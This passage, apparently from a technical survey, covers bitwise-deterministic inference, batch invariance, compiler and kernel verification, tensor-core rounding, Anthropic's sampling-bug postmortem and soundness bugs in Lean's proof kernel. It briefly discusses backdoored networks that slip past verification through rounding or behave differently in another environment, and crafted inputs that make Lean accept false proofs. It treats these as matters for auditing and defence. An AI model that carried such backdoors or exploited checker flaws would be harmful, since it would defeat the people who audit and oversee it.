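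Quantisation reduces accuracy, and an ordinary accuracy test can understate the damage. On the 244 MNIST pictures, the network of Giacobbe and colleagues passed 90% accuracy at 7 bits, but the share of pictures it classified correctly and robustly reached 90% only at 9 bits. They also trained a network to predict students' mathematics scores and computed the largest possible difference in predicted score between two students who were identical except for gender. That difference rose from 15 points at 10 bits to 22 at 6 bits, while the average test error stayed between 4.1 and 4.6 points.

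## Making a computation deterministic and showing that it is

Floating-point sums usually depend on the order of addition, unlike integer sums without overflow, so two runs of the same model on the same input can give different results if they add in different orders. Determinism means that the same inputs always give the same bits, and anyone who claims it has to list what is held fixed and what may change.

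### What may change between two runs

| Kind of determinism | What may change | What typically breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Run-to-run | Only the timing | Cores add to a shared total in whatever order they finish |
| Batch invariance | The other requests processed at the same time | The library splits sums differently for small and large batches |
| Across device counts | The number of graphics processors (GPUs) | Each GPU computes part of a sum |
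| Across hardware | The chip model or maker | Chips group and round sums differently |
| Across versions | The library, compiler or driver | An update selects another algorithm |

A system can have one kind of determinism without having the next. In *CertiSum*, Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) put 32 general-knowledge questions to the language model Qwen3-8B, using deterministic bfloat16 arithmetic. When they asked each question alone, the model gave the same answer every time. When they processed the questions in batches of four, 3 of the 32 answers changed. When they also spread the model over four GPUs, 7 answers differed from the originals.

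Software libraries often guarantee only the first kind, and only under certain conditions. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026), PyTorch's deterministic mode covers a single release on a single platform, and raises an error for operations that have no deterministic version. Intel's oneMKL library gives bitwise identical results only while the executable, the instruction set and the number of threads stay the same.

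A language model usually draws each token at random, according to the probabilities that softmax gives. Setting the "temperature" to 0 makes the model always pick the token with the highest score. This removes the randomness of sampling, but rounding can still change which score is highest.

A random draw can be deterministic if its seed is a declared input. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a program for running language models, uses the seed to compute noise for each candidate token, adds the noise to the token's score and picks the token with the highest total. The same scores and seed always give the same token, and a new seed can give a different one. The seed fixes only the noise, so the same seed can still produce different text if rounding changes the scores.

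### How splitting a sum changes an answer

Adding 2048 + 1 + 1 from left to right in float16 gives 2048, because each 1 is lost to rounding, as in the earlier sum of 4,096 ones. Adding the ones first gives the correct sum, 2048 + 2 = 2050.

Suppose that a neuron has to add the four products 2048, 0, 1 and 1. A single core working from left to right returns 2048. If the library splits the products between two cores, the first computes 2048 + 0 and the second computes 1 + 1, so the total is 2050. Both versions are repeatable, and their results differ only because the library used a different number of cores.

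If the neuron then adds a bias of −2048, its score is 0 in the first version and 2 in the second, so a competing class with a score of 1 wins only in the first. Large models usually accumulate in float32, which makes the discrepancies much smaller, but in a long text the top two scores are likely to be nearly equal at some token. Once one token changes, the model generates the rest from a different text.

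### Why a server's answers vary

In September 2025, Thinking Machines investigated why language-model servers give varying answers at temperature 0. The usual explanation was atomic additions. If 100 cores each add a number to a shared total, the hardware ensures that no number gets lost, but the order of the additions depends on which cores finish first. A program that works this way can return different bits for the same input.

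The forward pass of a typical language model, which computes its output, contains no atomic additions. It usually has enough separate sums for each core to compute whole sums by itself. When a library has to split a sum between cores, it can store the partial totals and combine them in a fixed order with little loss of speed. Thinking Machines multiplied the same two bfloat16 matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got the same bits every time.

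One exception is a program for LoRA, a method that adapts a model by adding small matrices to it. *Reproducible LoRA Inference Through Deterministic Split-K Reduction* (2026) finds that the program's atomic additions can happen in a different order from run to run. Training is also more exposed to this problem, because fast implementations of attention's backward pass, which computes derivatives, often use atomic additions. Thinking Machines notes that a widely used alternative avoids them but does 40% more arithmetic. Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *DASH*, used better scheduling to make a deterministic backward pass up to 1.28 times as fast.

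For ordinary inference, Thinking Machines traced the variation to the server's load. A server processes several users' requests together, and the size of this batch depends on how many requests arrive. The way the library splits its sums depends on the batch size, so the same request can produce different answers. The server is deterministic given the complete set of requests, but a user controls only one of them.

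To demonstrate the effect, Thinking Machines multiplied one row by a matrix, first alone and then as part of a 2,048-row batch. The two results should have been identical, but the largest difference between them was 1,669.25. The example exaggerates the problem because its products are as large as a million and mostly cancel.

### Making each operation batch-invariant

To make a model batch-invariant, programmers have to fix the reduction order in the three operations that contain long sums.

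Normalisation is the easiest operation to make batch-invariant. Each core takes one row of the batch and computes the whole sum for that row. When there are fewer rows than cores, an ordinary library would split each row across several cores to use the spare ones. A batch-invariant version leaves the spare cores idle or uses the same split for every batch size.

In matrix multiplication, each core computes a rectangular tile of the output and does the whole sum for each entry in it. Small batches produce too few tiles to use all the cores, so libraries split the sums or switch to different hardware instructions, and either change may alter the order of the additions. Thinking Machines instead used one configuration for all matrix sizes, which ran about 20% slower than cuBLAS, NVIDIA's matrix library.

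Attention is harder to make deterministic because it also sums over positions in the text. The server stores earlier positions in a cache and may process new ones in pieces. Suppose the program handles positions in blocks of 32, with 80 positions in the cache and 48 new ones. If it treats the two groups separately, it needs three blocks for the cached positions and two for the new ones. If all 128 positions arrive together, it needs four blocks and groups the sum differently. To avoid this, the program should put the new positions in the cache before computing attention, so that the blocks always start in the same places.

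Generating one token at a time leaves little work to divide among cores, so attention usually has to split its sums across them. Ordinary libraries set the number of pieces according to the load. With 1,000 positions and four cores available, each core would take 250. Thinking Machines fixed the size of the pieces instead, so 1,000 positions are split into three pieces of 256 and one of 232 whatever the load.

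The program that schedules requests can still make the computation nondeterministic. LMSYS gives the example of two 6,000-token requests on a server that processes up to 8,192 tokens at once. After the first request, there is room for 2,192 tokens of the second, which is divided into fixed 2,048-token pieces. Filling that room would split the second piece at a point that depends on the length of the first request. SGLang's deterministic mode therefore takes only 2,048 tokens of the second request and leaves the rest for the next round.

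Thinking Machines tested its batch-invariant kernels on a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters. It requested 1,000 completions of "Tell me about Richard Feynman" at temperature 0, each 1,000 tokens long. The ordinary server produced 80 different completions, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 agreed for the first 102 tokens. Starting at the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". With the batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 completions were identical.

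Making the server deterministic slowed it considerably. On a smaller model, 1,000 short completions took 26 seconds with the ordinary server, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version, and 42 seconds with a later version that improved the attention computation.

### Changing the number of GPUs

Batch-invariant kernels do not by themselves give the same bits on different numbers of GPUs. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025; published at ICML 2026) studies this problem. Tensor parallelism divides each weight matrix among several GPUs. In some layers, each GPU computes complete sums for some of the outputs, so the number of GPUs makes no difference. In the last matrix of each attention or feed-forward block, however, each GPU holds only some of the inputs to every sum, so the GPUs must add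 their partial totals.

Splitting the four products from the earlier example across GPUs can also change their sum. One GPU adding 2048, 0, 1 and 1 from left to right gets 2048, while two GPUs with two products each get 2050. Zhang and colleagues make all configurations follow the same binary tree, here (2048 + 0) + (1 + 1). One GPU can compute the whole tree, two can compute one pair each, and four can hold one product each and combine them in the same pairs, so the total is 2050 in every case.

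The tests covered four models on mathematics problems, using random sampling with fixed seeds. Qwen3-8B ran in 12 configurations, combining three batch sizes with one, two, four and eight GPUs. On problems from the AIME 2024 competition, the ordinary program produced 12 different outputs per problem, one for each configuration. Batch-invariant kernels alone reduced this to an average of 7.87, and adding the fixed tree reduced it to 1.

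The batch-invariant kernels gave the same results across batch sizes on one GPU. They also did so on two GPUs, because combining two partial totals takes a single addition and a + b equals b + a. However, the one-GPU results differed from the two-GPU results. With more than two GPUs, changing the batch size could also change the output.

### When training and inference disagree

In reinforcement learning, a language model generates answers, a program scores them, and training makes the tokens in answers that score well more likely. Developers often use one program to generate text quickly and another to calculate the updates to the weights. Both load the same weights, but they may add numbers in different orders and so assign slightly different probabilities to the same token.

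The basic update rule assumes that the text came from the model being updated. If the generating program assigns a token a probability of 0.40 and the training program assigns it 0.38, the token appears about 5% more often than the training program's probability implies. One correction, called importance weighting, multiplies the token's update by 0.38/0.40. Without a correction, training is "off-policy", meaning that it uses text from a slightly different model.

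In one experiment by Thinking Machines, the model's reward collapsed partway through training when the researchers didn't correct for this mismatch. Either importance weighting or making the two programs agree bit for bit prevented the collapse.

Zhang and colleagues also achieved exact agreement while spreading generation over four GPUs and training without tensor parallelism. A small Qwen model reached 73% accuracy on school mathematics problems, compared with 68% using only batch-invariant kernels and 60% using ordinary ones. This is encouraging, but it is a single comparison on a small model, and the run with ordinary kernels did not use importance weighting, which could have improved its accuracy. The Thinking Machines result suggests that bitwise agreement is a clean way to fix the mismatch, but not the only way.

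### Deterministic modes and what they cost

By late 2026, several widely used programs offered a deterministic mode. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* documentation still describes its mode as beta, although it covers many models and GPUs from NVIDIA, AMD and Intel. When several GPUs share a sum, vLLM fixes the order in which it combines their results. The documentation lists an exception for data whose size is not a multiple of 16 bytes, because the method of combining it can then change with the batch size. It also says the mode may be slower but gives no figure.

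SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* lists support for several kinds of hardware and for seeded sampling, but some optimisations work only with certain attention libraries. With FlashInfer, for example, deterministic mode cannot reuse earlier computation on text that several requests share.

Yang and colleagues report that the developers of DeepSeek-V4 made their whole training system deterministic and batch-invariant. The developers replaced cuBLAS and avoided splitting sums where they could. In the backward pass, each GPU core writes to its own buffer, and the program adds the buffers in a fixed order.

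The table gives measured overheads. The comparison by Rhyner and colleagues supplied the figures for Megatron Core, a library for training large models, and for OPEN-1B, a project that replays training on different hardware.

| System | Same bits across | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Megatron Core | Repeated training runs | 2% slower |
| SGLang, September 2025 | Repeated runs and batch sizes, on one or two GPUs | 24–55% slower |
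| Fixed tree with batch-invariant kernels (Zhang and colleagues) | Repeated runs, batch sizes and numbers of GPUs | 22–63% slower |
| CertiSum (Rhyner and colleagues) | Repeated runs, batch sizes, numbers of GPUs, and AMD and NVIDIA chips | 12–61% slower on larger inputs |
| OPEN-1B | Repeated runs and different hardware | 5.2–6.8 times the running time |

These figures have different baselines and cover both training and inference, so they can't be used to rank the systems. They do show that run-to-run determinism can add almost no overhead, while stronger kinds of determinism usually add a noticeable amount. LMSYS recommended SGLang's deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

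### Evidence from repeated tests

The simplest way to check whether a computation is deterministic is to repeat it. LMSYS ran several tests of SGLang with 50 trials each, varying the batch size, mixing short and long prompts, and changing how much text the prompts shared. SGLang produced up to 18 different outputs per test in normal mode, but only one in every test in deterministic mode.

But normal mode also produced just one output in two of the tests, so passing a test is weak evidence of determinism, because a test can easily miss a rare difference. If a server wrote "New York City" in 8 of every 1,000 completions, as in the Feynman experiment, 50 independent runs would have about a two-in-three chance of all producing the same output.

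Comparing text can also miss numerical differences that have not yet changed a token. Rhyner and colleagues therefore compared the probabilities of all tokens at each of 2,048 positions, and found that CertiSum's matched bit for bit. This test is much stricter, but it covers only the inputs, batch sizes and machines tried. *Investigating Flaky `test_eagle_dp`*, by an engineer writing as monishver11, traced an intermittent failure in one of vLLM's tests to a loss of batch invariance on NVIDIA's L4 GPUs.

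### Recovering the order by probing

Another approach is to work out the reduction order from a program's outputs. *Revealing Floating-Point Accumulation Orders in Software/Hardware Implementations* (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2024) presents FPRev, a tool that does this without access to the source code. FPRev sets every number in a sum to 1, then replaces two of them with M and −M, where M is so large that adding 1 does not change it. Any 1 added to M or −M before they cancel disappears, so the output is the number of ones added after the cancellation.

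For a sum of four numbers, three such probes distinguish adding from left to right from adding in pairs:

| Numbers | Left to right | In pairs |
|---|---|---|
| M, −M, 1, 1 | 2 | 2 |
| M, 1, −M, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| M, 1, 1, −M | 0 | 0 |

Subtracting the output from the number of terms in the sum gives the size of the smallest group that contains both M and −M. FPRev uses these sizes to build the tree of additions. For a sum of n numbers, it needs between roughly n and n² runs, whereas the number of possible orders grows exponentially.

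Xie and colleagues found that PyTorch's ordinary summation used the same order of addition on three generations of NVIDIA GPU, but its matrix multiplication did not. The GPUs' matrix units, called tensor cores, add 4 products to the running total at once on the V100, 8 on the A100 and 16 on the H100. A program can therefore return different bits on these chips even if it fixes the order of its instructions.

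FPRev's result is correct only if the program adds numbers in a fixed order for a given input length and machine. The tool does not cover atomic additions or methods that choose the order based on the values. A summation tree found for one matrix size may not apply to another, because the library may use a different kernel.

Yang and colleagues addressed the last problem for cuBLAS. They used similar probes to recover its order of addition, and queried the library systematically to find which method it selects for each matrix size. They then wrote their own kernels to follow the same rules. On one GPU model, they compared the results for 110,813 random float16 matrix sizes, using ten sets of values for each. Every result matched except at 60 sizes, where cuBLAS itself left out the end of the sum. This is strong evidence about particular versions of cuBLAS on particular chips, but an update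 could change the rules. Matching cuBLAS also does not make a kernel batch-invariant, because the order of addition in cuBLAS depends on the matrix size.

### Proving it from a fixed order

A proof can cover every input value at once. Suppose two runs use the same tree of additions on the same numbers, and the machine's addition always gives the same output for the same two inputs. The additions at the bottom of the tree then give the same bits in both runs. These results are inputs to the next level, which therefore also gives the same bits, and so on up to the total. Zhang and colleagues use a fixed tree of this kind to prove their result for different numbers of GPUs.

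The proof assumes that the compiled program follows the tree. Yang and colleagues check this with a tool that reads the compiled code of two GPU kernels and reconstructs their trees. It certifies the kernels as equivalent, meaning that they give the same bits, only if the trees match. They tested the tool on 51,152 compiled versions of various kernels on one GPU model, and every equivalence it certified held on the hardware. The tool sometimes treats two equivalent kernels as different.

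It also relies on a model of the hardware. For 16-bit inputs, Yang and colleagues assume that a tensor-core instruction adds its products exactly and rounds once. Their measurements agree with this, but Xie and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which tensor cores cut off low bits before adding. A fixed order therefore gives the same result across runs on one kind of chip, but not necessarily across chips that round differently.

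### Proving it from an exact accumulator

The alternative is a form of reproducible summation that rounds only after the sum is complete. If the accumulator is wide enough to hold every partial total exactly, the order of the additions does not affect the result, and the single rounding gives the same bits everywhere. According to Yang and colleagues, an accumulator for any dot product of double-precision numbers needs 4,288 bits. Rhyner and colleagues report that ExBLAS, a library of this type, can make matrix multiplication up to 16 times slower.

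Exact sums take much less computation in small number formats. CertiSum uses MXFP4, a 4-bit format in which each block of 32 numbers shares a power-of-two scale. Before scaling, the only possible magnitudes are 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. If all the blocks have the same scale, every number is an integer from −12 to 12 in units of half that scale. The product of two such integers has a magnitude of at most 144, so 4,096 products total at most 589,824 in magnitude. Float32 can hold every integer up to 2^24, or about 16.8 million, so every partial sum is exact regardless of the order of addition.

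Different scales can break this guarantee. If most blocks in one vector have a scale 64 times that of the smallest, their integers can reach 768 and the worst-case total is about 38 million, which exceeds the limit of 2^24. CertiSum therefore calculates an upper bound on the sum of the absolute products, for example by multiplying the sum of one vector's absolute values by the largest absolute value in the other. If the bound is below 2^24 and no value can leave float32's normal range, CertiSum accepts the fast result. Otherwise it tries tighter bounds, and if those fail, it recomputes the sum exactly.

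On a corpus of educational web text, 24 bits were enough to add the terms exactly in any order for 99.2% of the matrix-multiplication outputs. CertiSum still runs attention and most weight-gradient calculations directly on slower exact kernels, because its check would rarely succeed there. It also defines the blocks by their position in the whole matrix. Otherwise, dividing the matrix among more GPUs could change the scales and therefore the numbers being added.

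Rhyner and colleagues used CertiSum to train Qwen3-8B for 200 steps on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs and obtained identical weights on both. With the manufacturers' 4-bit software, the training losses differed from the first step, by a median of 0.75% on web text and by up to 13.34%. In another experiment, they changed the number of GPUs and the division of work four times during training, and CertiSum's results stayed the same.

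The proof assumes that the hardware returns the exact sum whenever float32 can represent it. It also assumes that all machines compute functions such as the exponential identically, and that every run uses the same data order, starting state and random choices.

### What determinism is good for

With a deterministic system, developers can replay a failure and attribute any difference between two runs to something they changed. They can also require a new kernel to match a reference bit for bit, instead of accepting results within a tolerance that might hide a mistake. An outside auditor can repeat a training run to check that the published weights come from the claimed data and code. Rhyner and colleagues note that without reproducibility, such an audit could miss a backdoor. When the order of operations is known and fixed, developers can also apply the interval bounds that Szász and colleagues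 proved sound for such programs.

Determinism does not make the answers correct. A float16 program that adds 2048 + 1 + 1 from left to right returns 2048 every time, although the true total is 2050. Repeating a faulty cuBLAS multiplication would not reveal that it had left out part of the sum. Determinism also does not make a network robust, since a slightly different question can still receive a very different answer. In the Feynman experiment, batch-invariant kernels reduced 80 different completions to one, but the method does not ensure that this is the most accurate completion, or even the most common.

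## Checking compilers, chips and the proof checker

A theorem about a specified network holds for the deployed network only if every step from the specification to the chip preserves the arithmetic. The trusted base consists of everything on that path that must be correct but has not been proved correct.

| Step | What can go wrong | What proofs exist for | What is left to tests or trust |
|---|---|---|---|
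| Model export | An operator changes its meaning | Very little, because ONNX has no formal semantics | Agreement between the original and the exported network |
| Graph rewriting | A rule fails for some tensor shapes or changes the rounding | Many individual rules | The other rules, and the code that applies them |
| Compiler | A sum changes its order or precision | A whole compiler for C, and single compilations in other languages | The chip maker's assembler and driver |
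| GPU kernel | A wrong index, a wrong formula or missing synchronisation | The equivalence of particular kernels to a reference | The reference itself, and other input shapes |
| Arithmetic unit | A design error, undocumented rounding or a defective chip | Some chip designs | The rounding rule, and the condition of each chip |
| Proof checker | It accepts a false proof | The consistency of the logic, relative to set theory | The program that implements the logic |

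### Rewrites that hold only over the reals

Compilers speed up programs by replacing formulas with cheaper ones. Many of these replacements are correct over the reals but not in floating point.

| Original | Replacement | Example | Original result | New result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (x + 2^24) − 2^24 | x | x = 1 in float32 | 0 | 1 |
| x/3 | x × (1/3) | x = 5 in the toy system with p = 3 | 1.75 | 1.5 |
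| x × 0 | 0 | x = ∞ | NaN | 0 |
| the test "x equals x" | true | x is NaN | false | true |

In the second row, 1/3 rounds to 0.3125 before the multiplication, so the replacement rounds twice. The replacement in the last row can do the most damage, because programmers often detect a NaN by testing whether a number differs from itself, and a compiler that makes this replacement deletes the test.

Many compilers make such replacements only if the programmer turns on the fast-math option. Yang and colleagues report that the compiler for DeepSeek-V4 leaves it off by default. They also describe two ways to gain more confidence in a compiler. CompCert, a C compiler, has a machine-checked proof that it preserves the meaning of every program it compiles, including the floating-point arithmetic. The alternative is translation validation, which uses a solver to check, one compilation at a time, whether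 the output can behave differently from the input. Alive-FP does this for floating-point rewrites in LLVM, a widely used compiler framework. MLIR-TV does it for a framework common in deep learning, but it only approximates floating-point sums so that the solver can finish.

### Proving tensor rewrites

A machine-learning compiler simplifies the graph of tensor operations before generating code. XLA, the compiler for Google's TPU chips, has hundreds of rules for this, and its developers rely on unit tests to check them. In *TensorRight*, Arora, Lu and colleagues (2025) prove such rules correct for tensors of any size with any number of axes.

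Testing a rule only on small cases can be misleading. One such rule equates two ways of shrinking a tensor. The left side keeps the first half of each axis, rounded up, and the right side keeps every second entry along each axis, starting with the first. Both sides then set an entry to 0 unless at least one of its indices is 0. The vector (a, b, c) shrinks to (a, b) on the left and (a, c) on the right, but both then become (a, 0), so the rule holds. For a 3 × 3 matrix with rows (a, b, c), (d, e, f) and (g, h, i), the rule fails because the left side gives the rows (a, b) and (d, 0), while the right side gives (a, c) and (g, 0).

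For each rule, TensorRight calculates a number of axes beyond which no new kind of failure can appear, and an SMT solver then checks every case up to that number. Arora and colleagues could express 121 of 175 XLA rules in their language and proved 115 of them, almost all in under a second. The best earlier automatic system could express 18 and verify 16, and only for tensors of fixed size.

TensorRight can also help improve the compiler. One XLA rule for merging padding into a convolution skips the difficult case because, according to a comment in the source code, "we cowardly refuse to think about it". TensorRight proved that a version of the rule covering this case is correct.

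The number format doesn't affect whether a rule is correct if the rule only moves or deletes entries, as in the slicing example. But regrouping a sum can change the bits of the computed result even when the rule is true over the reals, so anyone proving such a rule has to state which arithmetic the proof covers.

### Checking GPU kernels

Developers usually test a new GPU kernel by running it on random inputs and checking that its results match those of a trusted version within a tolerance. The tolerance is necessary because correct kernels round differently, but it can hide a wrong formula.

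Vu and Tan (2026), in *RACER*, found a sign error in a normalisation kernel. The kernel stores r = 1/√(variance + ε) and later recovers the variance from it. The correct formula is 1/r² − ε, but the kernel computes 1/r² + ε, which is too large by 2ε. If ε is 10^−5 and the variance is 1, the error is only 0.002%. If the variance is also 10^−5, the result is three times the correct value.

The tool RACER treats the inputs as unknowns and works through the instructions to build an algebraic expression for each output entry. It then subtracts the reference kernel's expression and checks whether the difference simplifies to 0. For the normalisation kernel the difference is 2ε, which a comparison with a tolerance could miss. If the algebra is inconclusive, RACER looks for an input on which the two expressions differ. It reports "unknown" if it can neither find one nor prove equality.

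Vu and Tan checked 2,408 kernels from 41 projects and found 82 bugs, 76 of them new. Developers or independent contributors have confirmed 41 of the new ones. By Vu and Tan's assessment, a tester who could try every possible tensor value would still catch only 47 of the 82. The other bugs include reads of uninitialised memory, writes past the end of an array, and errors smaller than the tolerance. Volta, the closest earlier tool, from *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (2025), detected 9. This comparison favours RACER because it uses only bugs that RACER's developers found.

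RACER treats floating-point instructions as exact real arithmetic, so it cannot distinguish a bfloat16 sum that gets stuck at 256 from a float32 sum that reaches 512. It also checks one combination of tensor shapes and launch settings at a time. A "yes" from RACER therefore means that the kernel evaluates the right formula for that combination, but establishing its accuracy requires a separate rounding bound.

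The bit-level checker of Yang and colleagues determines whether two compiled kernels round in the same places. Both tools can read PTX, the lowest-level NVIDIA instruction set with public documentation. NVIDIA's assembler then turns PTX into machine code, and Yang and colleagues warn that it may regroup a sum. The driver sometimes does this translation when the program loads, so a driver update can change the results of an unedited program.

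### Matrix units with undocumented rounding

A proof about the bits of a matrix product needs a model of the tensor cores that compute it. NVIDIA says that the tensor cores in its Volta chips multiply float16 numbers exactly and add the products in float32. According to *An SMT Formalization of Mixed-Precision Matrix Multiplication* (2025), this description leaves out details such as the rounding mode.

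Well-chosen inputs can reveal the missing rule. Suppose the accumulator holds 1, where the float32 spacing above it is 2^−23, and the tensor core adds one or two tiny products. Three plausible designs give different results:

| Sum | Exact sum, rounded once to nearest | Rounded to nearest after each addition | Bits below 2^−23 cut off before adding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 2^−24 + 2^−24 | 1 + 2^−23 | 1 | 1 |
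| 1 + 1.5 × 2^−24 | 1 + 2^−23 | 1 + 2^−23 | 1 |

No two designs give the same results for both sums, so two runs are enough to tell the three apart. Given two candidate models, an SMT solver can automatically find inputs for which their results differ. The SMT formalisation covers three generations of tensor cores and uses solver-generated inputs to test the hardware. It also examines how many extra bits the adder needs. Five numbers just below 2 can add up to almost 10, which takes three more bits before the binary point than any one of them.

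Probing can show that a model of a chip is wrong but cannot prove it right, because the chip may behave differently on an untested input. The evidence from Yang and colleagues matches the first design in the table, while the conflicting evidence from Xie and colleagues matches the third. The rule may depend on the chip generation and number format, so a certificate should name both.

### Silent hardware errors

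A chip can also return a wrong result without reporting a fault, because of a manufacturing defect, ageing or a stray particle that flips a bit. In float32, flipping one bit of the number 1 can turn it into 1 + 2^−23, 0.5 or infinity, depending on the bit. A proof about the program can't rule out such errors, because it assumes that the chip executes each instruction correctly. A proof of the chip's design can't rule them out either, because an individual chip can differ from its design.

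Systems therefore have to look for these errors while they run. Repeating a calculation on the same chip can miss a permanent defect, so the second run should use a different chip. If the program is deterministic across the two chips, any difference in the bits reveals a fault.

A checksum can check a matrix product with less work than repeating the multiplication. Let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), so its columns add up to 62 and 72. The program can also get these totals by adding up the columns of A, which gives (4, 6), and multiplying that by B. If a faulty chip returns 51 instead of 50, the product's second column adds up to 73 instead of 72, and the check fails. With integers that don't overflow, the totals must match exactly. In floating point, rounding can make them differ slightly, so the check needs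 a tolerance and can miss small errors.

### Anthropic's missing tokens

In August and early September 2025, some users of Anthropic's Claude models received unusually poor answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the problem to three separate bugs. One sent requests to the wrong servers, and another sometimes gave high probabilities to unsuitable tokens, such as Thai characters in an English answer. The third involved numerical precision and a compiler.

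Claude picks its next token at random from the most probable ones, using just enough of them for their probabilities to add up to a threshold such as 0.99. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the version for Google's TPUs sometimes dropped the most probable token when the temperature was 0. They added a workaround for that case.

They later traced this fault to mixed precision. The model computed probabilities in bfloat16, but the TPU's vector processor works in float32, and XLA may convert some operations to float32 to save time. The `xla_allow_excess_precision` setting permits this and is on by default. As a result, operations that should have agreed on the most probable token used different precisions and sometimes disagreed.

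An invented example shows how a token can disappear. Suppose the highest probability is 0.2505, which rounds to 0.25 in bfloat16. One operation finds the maximum in float32 and gets 0.2505. Another then keeps only tokens whose bfloat16 probability is at least 0.2505, so it discards the top token.

In late August 2025 (the postmortem gives both the 25th and the 26th), Anthropic deployed new sampling code that fixed the precision problem. The engineers also removed the workaround, since the cause seemed to be gone. But it had been hiding a second fault, in an operation called approximate top-k, which quickly finds the most probable tokens. Its errors should affect only the least probable of those tokens, but for certain batch sizes and model configurations, a compiler bug made it return completely wrong results.

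The bug was hard to reproduce because it depended on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on. The same code also gave correct results on ordinary processors. Anthropic's evaluations missed the bug, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The company confirmed that the bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and believes it may have affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. It reversed the change for Haiku on 4 September and for Opus 3 on 12 September. It then switched to an exact top-k operation and moved some other operations to float32, accepting a small loss of speed.

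### Which proof would have caught it

The proof needs to show only that the most probable token is always among the candidates. A robustness certificate or a deviation bound for the network would not have helped, because both faults occurred after the network had computed its scores.

A proof that XLA follows its own rules would have succeeded despite the precision fault, because those rules permit the extra precision. Trying to prove that the sampling code is correct whichever precision the compiler chooses for each operation would have exposed the fault, because that proof would have failed.

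The top-k fault was a compiler error, so catching it would have required translation validation of the compiled program for every batch size in use. A proof about top-k in isolation might have missed it, because the bug depended on the surrounding operations. RACER could not have done this check because it reads NVIDIA's instruction set, not the TPU's.

A run-time check would probably have been the most practical protection. The program can find the highest probability in one pass over the tokens and confirm that top-k returned a token with that probability. The check must set its own precision explicitly, or it could have the same mismatch as the original code.

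### Faults in Lean's kernel

All the machine-checked proofs also depend on the proof checker being correct. In 2026, researchers using AI models found several ways to make Lean accept a false theorem. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) describes three of these flaws, which the September release fixed. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported all three, using the company's internal models.

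- *An order-dependent cache.* The kernel has a test for whether two terms are equal, which may fail to recognise some equal terms. If it had confirmed a = b and b = c, the cache also recorded a = c, even if the direct test would have failed. The kernel's answers therefore depended on earlier questions, and a crafted input used this to prove a falsehood.
- *A missing check on propositions.* Lean treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal, so nobody may extract data from a proof. When the kernel could not tell whether something was a proposition, it assumed that it was not and allowed the extraction. Two "equal" proofs containing 0 and 1 would then give 0 = 1.
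- *A counter that overflowed.* Lean's runtime counts the references to each object in 32 bits and frees the object when none are left. An attacker could make the counter wrap around, so that the runtime freed an object still in use. With at least 18 GB of free memory, this led to a proof of a falsehood.

All three need a deliberately constructed input, so they are very unlikely to affect an honest proof. They matter when the proof comes from an untrusted source.

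Faults outside the kernel can have the same effect. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a nonsensical proof that Lean 4.33.1 marked as correct because of a fault in a string-slicing function. Lean 4.34.0 requires a recent version of GMP, a library for large integers, because bugs in older GMP versions could make Lean unsound.

### Second checkers

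A second checker is useful if it does not share the first one's faults. Nanoda is an independent Lean kernel written in Rust. Lean4lean is mostly written in Lean, and Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* calls it "not really an independent implementation" because it derives from the official kernel. The table shows how both checkers handled the three September faults and an earlier one from July.

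| Fault in the official kernel | Nanoda | Lean4lean |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked type parameters (July) | Did not share the fault, but an older version accepted the false proof because of another bug | Shared the fault |
| Order-dependent cache | Rejected both known exploits | Not reported |
| Missing check on propositions | Accepted the false proof | Believed to be unaffected |
| Overflowing counter | Unaffected, because it does not use Lean's runtime | Possibly affected, because it runs on Lean's runtime |

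The July case began when Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* quotes the account by Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura. The official kernel failed to check one part of the proof. Nanoda checked that part but wrongly accepted it because of a separate bug. Nanoda's developer had fixed that bug a week before anyone reported the one in Lean, so users needed current versions of both checkers to be safe.

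Using two checkers gives strong protection against accidental errors, because a proof written in good faith is unlikely to trigger unrelated bugs in both. The protection is weaker against someone who searches for an invalid proof that both accept. Adding more checkers makes that search harder. Lean Kernel Arena now compares dozens of checkers on shared tests.

The Lean developers recommend a tool called comparator for checking untrusted proofs. According to Reservoir, Lean's package index, the user supplies a trusted file with the theorem's statement and a list of permitted axioms, and comparator checks the untrusted proof against them. It can also run nanoda. Comparator does not protect against every kernel fault, and Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) reports that the July bug worked even through it. The same reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) describes a bug, found with the help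 of GPT-5.6 Sol, that works only if malicious code runs in the same process as the kernel, which comparator prevents.

### Proof logs from solvers

An automatic solver is a much larger program than a proof kernel, and it may round its own calculations. Users can ask it for a log that a simpler program can check, so they don't have to trust the solver itself.

To prove the earlier claim that y = max(0, 2x + 1) never exceeds 3 for x between −1 and 1, the solver assumes y > 3 and splits the problem into two cases. If 2x + 1 ≤ 0, then y = 0, which contradicts y > 3. Otherwise y = 2x + 1, and the log records that multiplying x ≤ 1 by 2 and adding 1 gives y ≤ 3, again a contradiction. The checker only has to confirm, using exact fractions, that the cases cover every possibility and that the arithmetic is right, without searching for the steps itself.

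Such a log would have exposed the solver's mistake on Zombori and colleagues' backdoored network, where rounding had erased a 1. It would not have helped against networks that behave differently in another environment, because a log shows only that the constraints have no solution. If the constraints describe the network in real arithmetic, the result applies to the network in real arithmetic too. Logs can also become very long, since each split adds another case.

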